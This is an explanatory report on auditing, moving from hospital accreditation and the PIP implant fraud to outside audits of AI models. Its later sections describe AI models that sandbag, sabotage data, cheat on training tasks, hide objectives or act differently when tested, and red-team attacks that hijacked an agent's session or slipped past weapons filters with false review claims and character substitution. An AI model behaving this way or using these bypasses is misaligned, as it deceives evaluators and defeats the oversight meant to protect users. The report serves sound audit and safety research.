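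The Joint Commission cut its standards from 1,551 to 774, effective January 2026, after reviewing each one for redundancy and relevance, according to Katten's *The Joint Commission's 2025 Accreditation Overhaul*. The American Hospital Association's *Joint Commission streamlines accreditation process, removes over 700 requirements* (2025) adds that the redesign ties some certification programmes more closely to patients' outcomes. It is too early to know whether patients do better or worse under the shorter list.

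### Accredited and state-inspected hospitals

Lam and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected, using Medicare records of 4.2 million admissions in 2014 for 15 common illnesses and six types of surgery. They adjusted the results for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for each hospital's size, location and teaching status. They also compared hospitals within the same region.

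| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 points (−0.8 to −0.1) |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 points (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% | −0.8 points (−1.3 to −0.4) |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% | +0.3 points (−1.2 to 1.6) |
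| Patients' rating (out of five stars) | 3.2 | 3.4 | −0.2 stars (−0.3 to −0.1) |

Lam and colleagues conclude that accreditation had no meaningful association with mortality. Because they tested four main outcomes, they set a stricter threshold than usual for significance (P below 0.0125), and the difference in deaths among medical patients did not meet it (P = 0.03). But that difference was 0.4 percentage points, or one fewer death per 250 admissions, which would matter a great deal if accreditation caused it. The result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence that accreditation has no benefit.

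Pellegrini (2019), in a column published by the American College of Surgeons, objected that the two groups of hospitals were too different to compare. About 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, against 36% of the accredited ones, and only four state-inspected hospitals had 400 or more. Statistical adjustment is less reliable when the two groups have so few hospitals of similar size. Lam and colleagues expected any remaining bias to favour accreditation, since richer hospitals are more likely to pay for it.

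Pellegrini also cites a count of 170 published articles, 79% of which favoured accreditation or certification. However, this count gives weak and strong studies the same weight, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

Patients did no better at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission than at those accredited by its competitors. A newer comparison, *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, looked at 24 outcomes in hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission or its rival DNV and found a significant difference in only one, deaths from heart failure. With 24 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result. Accreditors may perform alike because they, like state agencies, must all enforce at least the same federal conditions. If so, their results are weak evidence about AI auditors, who have no common minimum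 standard.

### Better care while the inspectors are there

The Joint Commission doesn't announce its visits, so patients cannot choose or avoid an inspection week. Those admitted during one should resemble those admitted shortly before or after. In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) used this expected similarity to study 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. They compared 244,787 Medicare admissions in inspection weeks with 1,462,339 in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

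Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. That is about one fewer death per 830 admissions, or roughly 290 over the five years. Barnett and colleagues also shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the resulting changes. In major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93% during inspection weeks.

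The improvement faded soon after the inspectors left, Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, written for Harvard Medical School. It did not seem to come from the things inspectors look for, since infections, for example, were no rarer during their visits. Barnett and colleagues suspect that staff were more alert because they were being watched, but this is a guess, since they did not observe the staff.

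Earlier research summarised by the Joint Commission found a similar pattern in data from 1995 to 1997. Hospitals followed the standards more closely as an inspection approached, and the benefit began to diminish afterwards.

When a hospital improves its care during an inspection, that week's patients benefit, but inspectors learn less because they see the hospital at its best. AI models that behave differently when they detect a test create the same problem for evaluators.

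A brief improvement does little for patients overall. If the death rate fell by 0.12 points in one week out of every 78 to 156, the long-run rate would fall by only about 0.001 points. But inspections may also bring lasting improvements, such as a safer system for storing drugs. The study could not detect these, because they would lower deaths in the comparison weeks too.

The results of the two American studies could mean that accreditation adds little to a state inspection because both enforce similar rules, or that both kinds of inspection work mainly by putting staff on alert for a few days. Even if both explanations are true, inspections could still do a great deal of lasting good. Lam and colleagues compared two types of inspection, and Barnett and colleagues compared different weeks at hospitals that all had inspections. Neither study had an uninspected group, so neither shows what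 would happen without inspections.

### Inspecting the inspectors

In a summary of new rules, CMS (2026) criticises some accreditors for telling facilities in advance when they would visit, against its policy. It also says that some facilities kept their accreditation after CMS had expelled them from its programmes over safety. Accreditors also sold consulting services to the facilities they accredited, often just before an inspection, which created a conflict of interest similar to Arthur Andersen's at Enron.

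The new rules take effect in June 2027. According to CMS, they require unannounced visits and bar accreditors from running practice inspections for a client before its first accreditation or in the 12 months before a renewal. Accreditors whose performance is unacceptable will have to publish a plan to correct it. Hospitals will still choose and pay their accreditors.

CMS is also changing how it checks accreditors' work. State inspectors used to re-inspect some hospitals after an accreditor's visit. Under the new rules, they will accompany the accreditor instead, according to the American Hospital Association. This burdens hospitals less and lets the state watch the accreditor work. But accreditors, like hospital staff, may be more careful when they know someone is watching, so a good result may not reflect their usual inspections. A regulator of AI auditors could reduce this problem with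 surprise repeat tests like those in Gujarat.

### Studies with an uninspected group

To find out what inspections achieve, researchers need to compare inspected hospitals with uninspected ones, or with data from before inspections began. Very few studies meet a strict version of this requirement. Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey (2016), in *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes*, screened 3,941 records for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and found two eligible studies.

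One randomised trial covered 20 public hospitals in South Africa, 18 of which remained in the main analysis. Half went through an accreditation programme, in which the accreditor's staff helped them understand the standards and fix their failings before a formal inspection. The other half received no help or feedback. After about a year and a half, average compliance with the standards rose from 48% to 78% in the first group and stayed at 43% in the second.

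A separate research team measured eight indicators of quality, including patient satisfaction, the completeness of medical records and hospital sanitation. The median gain from the programme was 2.4 percentage points, and only one indicator, nurses' own view of clinical quality and teamwork, improved significantly more in the accredited group. The hospitals met the standards much better than before but improved little on these indicators.

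The trial had serious weaknesses, however. The accreditor's own surveyors, or teams it had hired, scored compliance. The researchers first measured the quality indicators months after the programme had begun and again only about nine months later, so they may have missed earlier or slower improvements. Because of measurement problems, they also dropped four indicators, including newborn deaths and surgical wound infections, which would have been more informative to patients than well-kept records.

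The other study covered inspections meant to reduce infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, at all of England's acute hospital trusts. Infections were already falling before the inspections started, and Flodgren and colleagues found no sign that the decline sped up afterwards. The National Health Service was running other infection-control measures at the same time, so the effect of the inspections is hard to isolate. Flodgren and colleagues rated the evidence from both studies as very uncertain.

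Their search ended in June 2015, and research since then has had mixed results. A broader review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, covered 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found a benefit and five found none. Some of the favourable studies compared hospitals that complied closely with accreditation standards with hospitals that complied less. Well-run hospitals probably both meet more standards and have fewer deaths, so these comparisons can't show that accreditation prevented any deaths.

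*Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reports fewer deaths from heart attacks and strokes in South Korean hospitals after they gained accreditation. It compares the same hospitals before and after, so general progress in treatment could explain some of the fall. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* uses a comparison group and finds no significant gains in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. It also finds a possible rise in deaths, with no clear explanation. *Association between regulator inspection and ratings on primary care prescribing* finds no overall link between inspections and prescribing by family doctors in England.

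Inspections may therefore help in some places and not in others, depending on how poor care was beforehand, how strict the inspectors are and what happens to hospitals that fail. Healthcare has relied on outside inspection for decades without good evidence on whether it improves care. AI regulators could avoid this by introducing audits in stages, so that researchers can compare how developers or products change after their first audit with how others change while still waiting for theirs.

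### The PIP breast implants

Inspectors can also check a company's procedures carefully and still miss a dangerous product. In the European Union, makers of high-risk medical devices need approval from a "notified body", often a private company, which the manufacturer chooses and pays. The German firm TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. It reviewed PIP's design documents and its quality system, the procedures and records meant to ensure that every implant matched the approved design.

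The approved design called for medical-grade silicone gel. PIP filled many implants with cheaper industrial-grade silicone, and these implants later proved prone to rupture (Hielard and Taix, 2018). More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*.

TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that employees hid the evidence before the inspectors came. The French medicines regulator discovered the fraud when it inspected the factory in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures.

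Three checks could have caught PIP at different points:

- **Auditing the process.** An inspector reads the written procedure, confirms that it names the approved gel and checks that staff have signed the production records. A company that falsifies its records can pass.
- **Testing the product.** A laboratory analyses implants taken from hospitals or distributors. Even if only half of PIP's implants had contained the wrong gel, five picked at random would have had a 97% chance of including at least one.
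- **Comparing records from different sources.** Suppose a factory sells 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each. It needs 30 tonnes. If its supplier delivered only 10 tonnes of approved gel, most of the implants must contain something else.

Testing the implants would have been the most direct way to expose PIP, but a product test only covers what a company has already made. A process audit can give some confidence about future products, provided the company follows its procedures honestly. Auditors need to do both, and they have to choose the test samples themselves.

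### The courts and the certifier

French judges have disagreed for more than a decade about how much TÜV should have done. In 2013 a court in Toulon held TÜV liable and ordered it to pay about $3,300 to each woman in the case. An appeal court reversed the decision in July 2015, so hundreds of women faced having to repay their damages. TÜV had maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to check the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

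In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice clarified the general duties of notified bodies but did not decide whether TÜV was liable (Mezher, 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*). A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps needed to meet its obligations.

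France's highest civil court applied this rule in October 2018 and ordered a retrial. TÜV had said that it checked PIP's records of raw materials. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019), the court reasoned that TÜV should therefore have investigated further, and might have found that PIP's purchases of the approved gel bore no relation to the number of implants sold.

Appeal courts reached very different decisions in 2021, and the high court ruled on four of the cases in May 2023 (TÜV Rheinland, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, 2023). In two 2024 rulings, the high court held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by specific facts, that could have exposed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

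In a separate criminal case, the courts convicted PIP's executives and recognised TÜV as a victim of their fraud, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*. An auditor can be a victim of fraud and still be negligent. In a commentary on one ruling against TÜV, the law firm CMS (unrelated to the US agency) warns certifiers that a manufacturer's fraud may not be a defence if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it.

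The scandal also led the EU to require notified bodies to visit makers of high-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of their products. TÜV's lawyers distinguished between certifying a process and certifying a product, but that distinction probably mattered less to patients who had trusted the certificate. Financial auditing has a similar expectation gap.

### What AI assessment has and lacks

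Patient deaths are easy to count and hard to falsify. Medicare records when its patients die, even after they leave the hospital, and researchers can adjust for how ill they were. AI evaluators can count some failures, such as successful attacks on a model's safeguards, but nobody has a full record of the harm people do with the model's help, and the worst harms may be too rare to count. Researchers with data on 4.2 million hospital admissions could not settle whether accreditation saves lives, so a few years without known serious harm after an AI audit would be little evidence that the audit worked.

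Professional licensing gives hospital inspectors some help, because doctors and nurses owe duties to their patients as well as to their employer and can lose their licence for covering up serious mistakes. AI engineers and the people who evaluate their models don't need a licence, so an AI auditor who interviews a developer's staff has to rely more on their goodwill and on whatever legal protection whistleblowers have.

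Healthcare regulators also receive reports of harm from people outside the company. Surgeons who removed ruptured PIP implants could see that something was wrong. Incident reporting for AI is less developed, and the person harmed may not know that a model was involved. For example, a business that receives a convincing fraudulent email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one.

A tester can open an ordinary account and examine a public AI model without telling the developer. The tester can also send it thousands of identical requests, which no hospital inspector could do with patients. But outsiders have no general right to inspect unreleased models or internal records without notice, so they usually depend on what the company provides, as TÜV did at PIP.

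An auditor with access to the live service could run a check similar to the comparison of gel purchases with implant sales. If a developer's procedures require a safety filter to screen every request, the auditor could compare the number of requests the filter screened in a month with the number the model answered. A large gap would show that some requests were bypassing the filter.

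## Tests of what an AI auditor can find with different access

How many flaws an AI auditor can find depends partly on what the developer lets the auditor see. In 2024, outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued that year, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that auditors needed more.

Casper and colleagues explain why black-box tests fall short. A model accepts a practically unlimited range of inputs, so auditors have to guess which ones to try and can easily miss rare failures. Auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, an auditor may not know whether the refusal came from the model or a filter.

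An auditor with grey-box access can see how close a model came to failing. If the model refuses a dangerous request but the auditor sees that it gave the opening of a helpful answer almost the same probability, the refusal is fragile and similar requests are worth trying. White-box access also lets the auditor retrain the model, which can reveal harmful abilities that it doesn't normally display.

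*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any informative audit. It argues that such testing carries fewer risks than deeper access and provides concrete evidence about the system, because the outputs reflect how the system would behave in practice. The two papers are compatible, since a minimum can still be insufficient. But more recent experiments raise doubts about how faithfully the outputs reflect that behavior and how much deeper access helps.

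### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a problem in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. The organisers know the right answer, which is almost never true of a real audit.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential auditing game in which they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave teams of auditors different kinds of access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but that tools that analyse a model's internal activity could recover the objective.

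Auditors did much worse in a game led by the UK AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could spot sandbagging, where a model conceals its true abilities during a test. The auditors received five models. Two were sandbagging, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead. The table shows how a team of three or four auditors performed in two rounds with the same models.

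| Round | Time | Methods allowed | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 person-hours | Reading transcripts, varying the prompts, measuring internal activity | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | 80 more person-hours | Retraining the models as well | 2 of 5 |

In the first round, the auditors missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. They classified only one of the five models correctly, while tossing a coin for each would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. This many false alarms make an audit useless, because a failing verdict no longer distinguishes bad models from good ones. Measurements of internal activity correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors found the results hard to trust.

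Retraining was the most useful method. Training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training mainly as a way for developers to remove sandbagging before they measure a model's abilities. An outside auditor would need permission to retrain the model, which few have.

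The game may have been harder than a typical audit because the other team trained its models to defeat the auditors. It also involved only one team of auditors, so it can't provide a reliable detection rate.

Anthropic had more success with an easier problem, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The company trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with these models and two harmless ones. A researcher then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

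The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of intent, but left it out when summarising thousands of conversations. The researcher found this evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An auditor who receives only a developer's averages could therefore miss a serious problem that the developer's tests had recorded.

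The researcher, Sam Bowman, plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits. The saboteurs misbehaved mostly in tasks that resembled the company's internal work, so an outsider who didn't know how Anthropic's staff use its models might not have thought of the right tests.

### Automated auditing agents

Human auditing games are expensive, and people can't replay one after learning the answer. Researchers have therefore built AI agents that investigate other models and can repeat the same audit many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that one such agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

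Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and had learned not to admit it. An agent questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool.

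| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Many varied prompts, with the start of the model's answer already written | 51.6% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

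The three most successful tools did not require a view of the model's internals, although ordinary users may not have the kind of access they need. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models trained more thoroughly against confessing.

White-box access could still be useful despite these results, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use good evidence. In one case, a tool pointed to programming competitions, which were closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools gave it false leads. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so newer agents would probably do better. But the scoring was generous, since the agent could succeed even if nine of its ten guesses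 were wrong, and the test included no harmless models to measure false alarms.

An auditor's success also depends on the kind of problem. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical models and found that an auditing agent detected racial bias more often than gender bias, and gender bias more often than age bias. Black-box audits worked better on models whose outputs stated the bias more openly (correlation 0.79). If an audit finds nothing, the model may therefore be fair, or it may have a bias that its outputs don't state.

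AI can help human auditors too. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to make a shopping assistant fail. Their attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time without AI help and 14.2% with it. But the participants often accepted the AI's judgements and draft reports with few changes, which weakens the human check that Anthropic's experiment depended on.

All these experiments used planted problems, and real ones may be easier or harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours help as much with naturally occurring ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planting a behaviour leaves unusually clear traces inside a model. If so, their success rates overstate how easily real problems can be found.

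### Internal activity and training records

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer white-box tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Auditing agents with this tool were better than other agents at finding the cause of a planted problem, and they could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

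The tool also helped Anthropic's researchers investigate a real fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translated activity suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. White-box access provided the clue, but the researchers needed the training data to confirm it. They also needed to check the tool's output, because it sometimes invents details.

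Some white-box tools share the blind spots of the models they examine. MINT Research's newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues with "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The researchers built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on submarines. Each oracle detected the other fixation but tended to miss that of the model it was built from. This is the problem of shared components that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, and it means auditors should be careful about using a tool built from the model they are examining.

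Training data can reveal problems that tests of the finished model miss. Lamerton and Roger planted a narrow loyalty to one person in several small models. Five standard black-box techniques detected it only when the auditor already knew who that person was, and even then the best technique succeeded in only 17% of attempts. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data could identify the planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although it became less precise as their share fell.

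Anthropic observed something similar with a test model called Hacker-Opus, according to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026). The model had learned to cheat on its training tasks, but standard automated audits gave it about the same scores as the version it started from. When Anthropic replayed its routine monitors over the training run, they flagged 97% of the tasks on which the model cheated at least 1% of the time. However, the model stated in its chain of thought that it was cheating, so the monitors might miss a model that reveals less there.

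These cases are a good argument for giving auditors access to training records as well as to the model.

### How models respond to tests and testers

Black-box results reflect ordinary use only if the model responds to the auditor as it would to an ordinary user. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that the internal activity of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, differed between test prompts and prompts from real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. These signs became less common when the researchers made the test more realistic.

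Anthropic acknowledges that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and that this limits what an audit can show about real use. An auditor who reads only the chain of thought could miss the problem. Even if white-box tools don't find the flaw itself, they could show that a good result may not be reliable.

Models also respond to who seems to be asking. In August 2026, researchers working with the evaluation organisation Transluce published a study of this effect (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, *User awareness in frontier models*). They gave Claude tasks unrelated to the user's identity and varied who the user appeared to be, using details such as an email address and a short note about the user's job. The 280 identities included well-known AI researchers, other celebrities and ordinary people.

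The average effects were small. Compared with ordinary users, well-known people in AI received answers that differed as follows:

- Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 1.4 percentage points.
- Its confidence that it could solve hard problems fell by 1.5 points.
- The grades it gave to other answers fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale.
- It reasoned before answering 4 points more often when asked to predict its own behaviour.

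Claude refused these users' borderline requests about as often as anyone else's. But the effects were much larger for some individuals. Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points for Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to be suspicious of Emily Bender, another well-known figure in AI.

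Zhong and colleagues then tested 24 models from several developers with Askell's identity. Twenty-two of the models became less confident about their own behaviour, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. Some of the newest models almost never mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, even though it affected their answers.

An average shift of one or two points would rarely change an audit's conclusion. But tests often use invented people and companies, so they could miss behaviour that appears only with a real and important user. Conversely, auditors who log in with their work email could see behaviour that ordinary users don't. The study found a weaker version of the same effect for unknown people with an address at an AI company, university or safety organisation. Auditors could easily check for this by repeating some tests from ordinary accounts.

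Test questions can also be unrealistic because they are too similar to each other. The UK AI Security Institute studied whether AI systems disclose that they are AI and found that real people's questions were far more varied than machine-written ones. Only 31% of people asked directly. The wording and context of the question affected the answer more than the choice of model did, so a test with a narrow set of questions could give a misleading result for any model.

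### Chat windows and programming interfaces

Most people use ChatGPT through a website or an app, but auditors usually use an application programming interface (API), which lets software query the model directly. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested whether the website and the API give the same results. They put 401 questions on social bias and safety to GPT-5.3 Instant through both, with and without web search, and asked each question three times. The table shows the share of correct answers.

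| Test | Website | API |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias, no search | 79.1% | 81.9% |
| Social bias, with search | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| Safety, no search | 85.9% | 88.5% |
| Safety, with search | 84.4% | 80.6% |

An auditor who used the API without search would slightly overrate the product people use on the website. With search on, the auditor would underrate it on the safety questions. The differences on the bias questions were small enough to be due to chance.

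Much of the variation also appeared between answers from the same interface. On the bias questions with search off, answers from the website and the API disagreed 13% of the time, but two answers from the API disagreed 9% of the time and two from the website 10%. Auditors therefore need to repeat their questions whichever interface they use. The interface had a much larger effect on which sources the model cited. With search on, only 4% of the web pages cited in answers to a given question appeared in both the website's and the API's answers.

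The model refused only six times in 4,812 responses, and it usually answered the same question on another attempt. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if users can get past it by asking again. This is true of dangerous requests, but these were multiple-choice questions about bias, so the result is weak evidence of how reliably the model refuses to help with weapons. The study also covered only one model and only users who had not logged in. Even so, an auditor who wants to describe a product should test some of the same questions in the version customers use.

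### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, which tie the strength of an audit's conclusion to the auditor's access. The last column of the table gives their forecast at the time.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with filters on or off; chain of thought; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | Already |
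| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months or longer | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampering with monitors or hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
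| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in encryption | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An AAL-2 auditor would confirm that the audited model is the one in use, which would solve part of the interface problem. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must pay the auditor.

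The "can detect" column lists informed expectations rather than measured results. For example, AAL-2 auditors are supposed to investigate sandbagging, but the team in the UK game misclassified most of the models even with some white-box access. No published experiment appears to have compared what auditors find at two different levels. A developer could run such a comparison by planting a few harmless faults in its models and records, then giving separate teams different access to look for them.

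The forecast for AAL-2 depended on better protection for trade secrets and agreement on methods, while the forecasts for the two higher levels depended on large investments starting soon. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have announced a completed AAL-2 audit, although METR has had access to several developers' internal models and raw chains of thought. There is no public sign that AAL-3 will be ready within weeks.

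There has been progress on one of the underlying technologies. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works, published a report on what it calls the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary language model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how it worked:

1. AVERI and Google both approved the software that would run the test.
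2. Encrypted test questions and the encrypted weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite entered a secure enclave, a protected area of Google's computers.
3. The hardware confirmed that the enclave was running the approved software.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

Google did not see the questions, so it could not train the model on them, and AVERI never saw the weights. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions. Hardware confirmation of this kind is one of the methods that AAL-4 calls for. The pilot made a black-box test harder to game, but the auditors still learned only what such a test can show, and the questions tested for harmful content in a small, older model.

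### Secrets, security and cost

A leak could do serious damage, because a thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards. Deeper access also exposes training methods that rivals would like to copy.

Developers sometimes argue that such access is also unnecessary. Casper and colleagues report that in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's draft AI law, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than looking at its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. The tests with training records are evidence against it, at least for hidden flaws. AuditBench gives it some support, because the best black-box tools in its tests outperformed the white-box ones.

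Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) researchers, who work at a British defence think tank, have tried to make the security debate more specific. In Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, they draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff of AI companies. They list seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
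- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- compromised login details
- access that persists

Their matrix gives each risk a severity rating under six types of access, from simple queries through to a model's internals, its training data and the computers it runs on. The researchers match the risks with technical, procedural or contractual protections and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should provide them. A developer that used the matrix would have to name the risk behind a refusal of access, and the evaluator could then offer a specific protection.

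The ratings are provisional because they rest on experts' judgement and little public information exists about actual incidents. Google, which has a stake in how people see these risks, supported the project, though Hurel and colleagues criticise the current situation, in which developers restrict access and evaluators can't work properly.

Several arrangements could reduce the risks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive documents to only a few members of the audit team, on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box access", in which auditors can run any analysis on the model through a controlled connection but can't copy its weights.

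Access can also come in stages. An auditor could begin with black-box tests and receive deeper access for a limited time if a particular claim requires it. This follows ordinary security principles that Hurel and colleagues recommend, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it when the work is done. But a model with a well-hidden flaw could pass the first stage and never reach the second, so auditors should run some deeper checks regardless of the early results.

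Cost is a weaker objection to auditing the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are well below what Enron paid Andersen for its audit in 2000, but they could be a serious burden for a small developer. Every audit also takes engineers' and safety staff's time.

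Secure enclaves and controlled connections can protect weights and test questions, but not what an auditor learns from an interview or an internal document. Developers have to rely on confidentiality agreements and the auditor's discretion to protect that information, as companies already do with their financial auditors.

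## Case reports of outside assessments of leading AI models

Several outside assessments of leading models are now public, though some are described only by the company that invited the assessor. Some assessors attacked a model's safeguards, while others reviewed the company's written case that its models were safe. The benefit is clearest where testers broke a safeguard and the developer then repaired it.

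### Government tests in 2025

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic during 2025, at public expense. Both companies described the work that September. The institutes' detailed reports stayed private, so most of what the public knows about the tests comes from the companies.

CAISI examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on a customer's behalf. Its staff found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, creating an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let a stranger take over the agent's session and impersonate the customer on other websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early but attacked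 the released version, so the fix came after launch.

The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, first for ChatGPT Agent and later for GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers helpful-only models and unpublished details of the safeguards. It also let them switch off individual protections, so they could attack one layer at a time and know which one had stopped them. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and the company changed its software and filters in response. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, one attack got past every layer of protection, and the company was still patching it at launch.

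Anthropic gave both institutes successive versions of the filters that screen Claude's conversations for help with weapons, including some it had not yet released. Testers got forbidden requests through by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed them, and by substituting characters to disguise the text. One attack worked so generally that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

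A working attack is unusually good evidence because the developer can reproduce it and try it again after fixing the flaw. Readers still have to rely on the companies' statements that the fixes worked.

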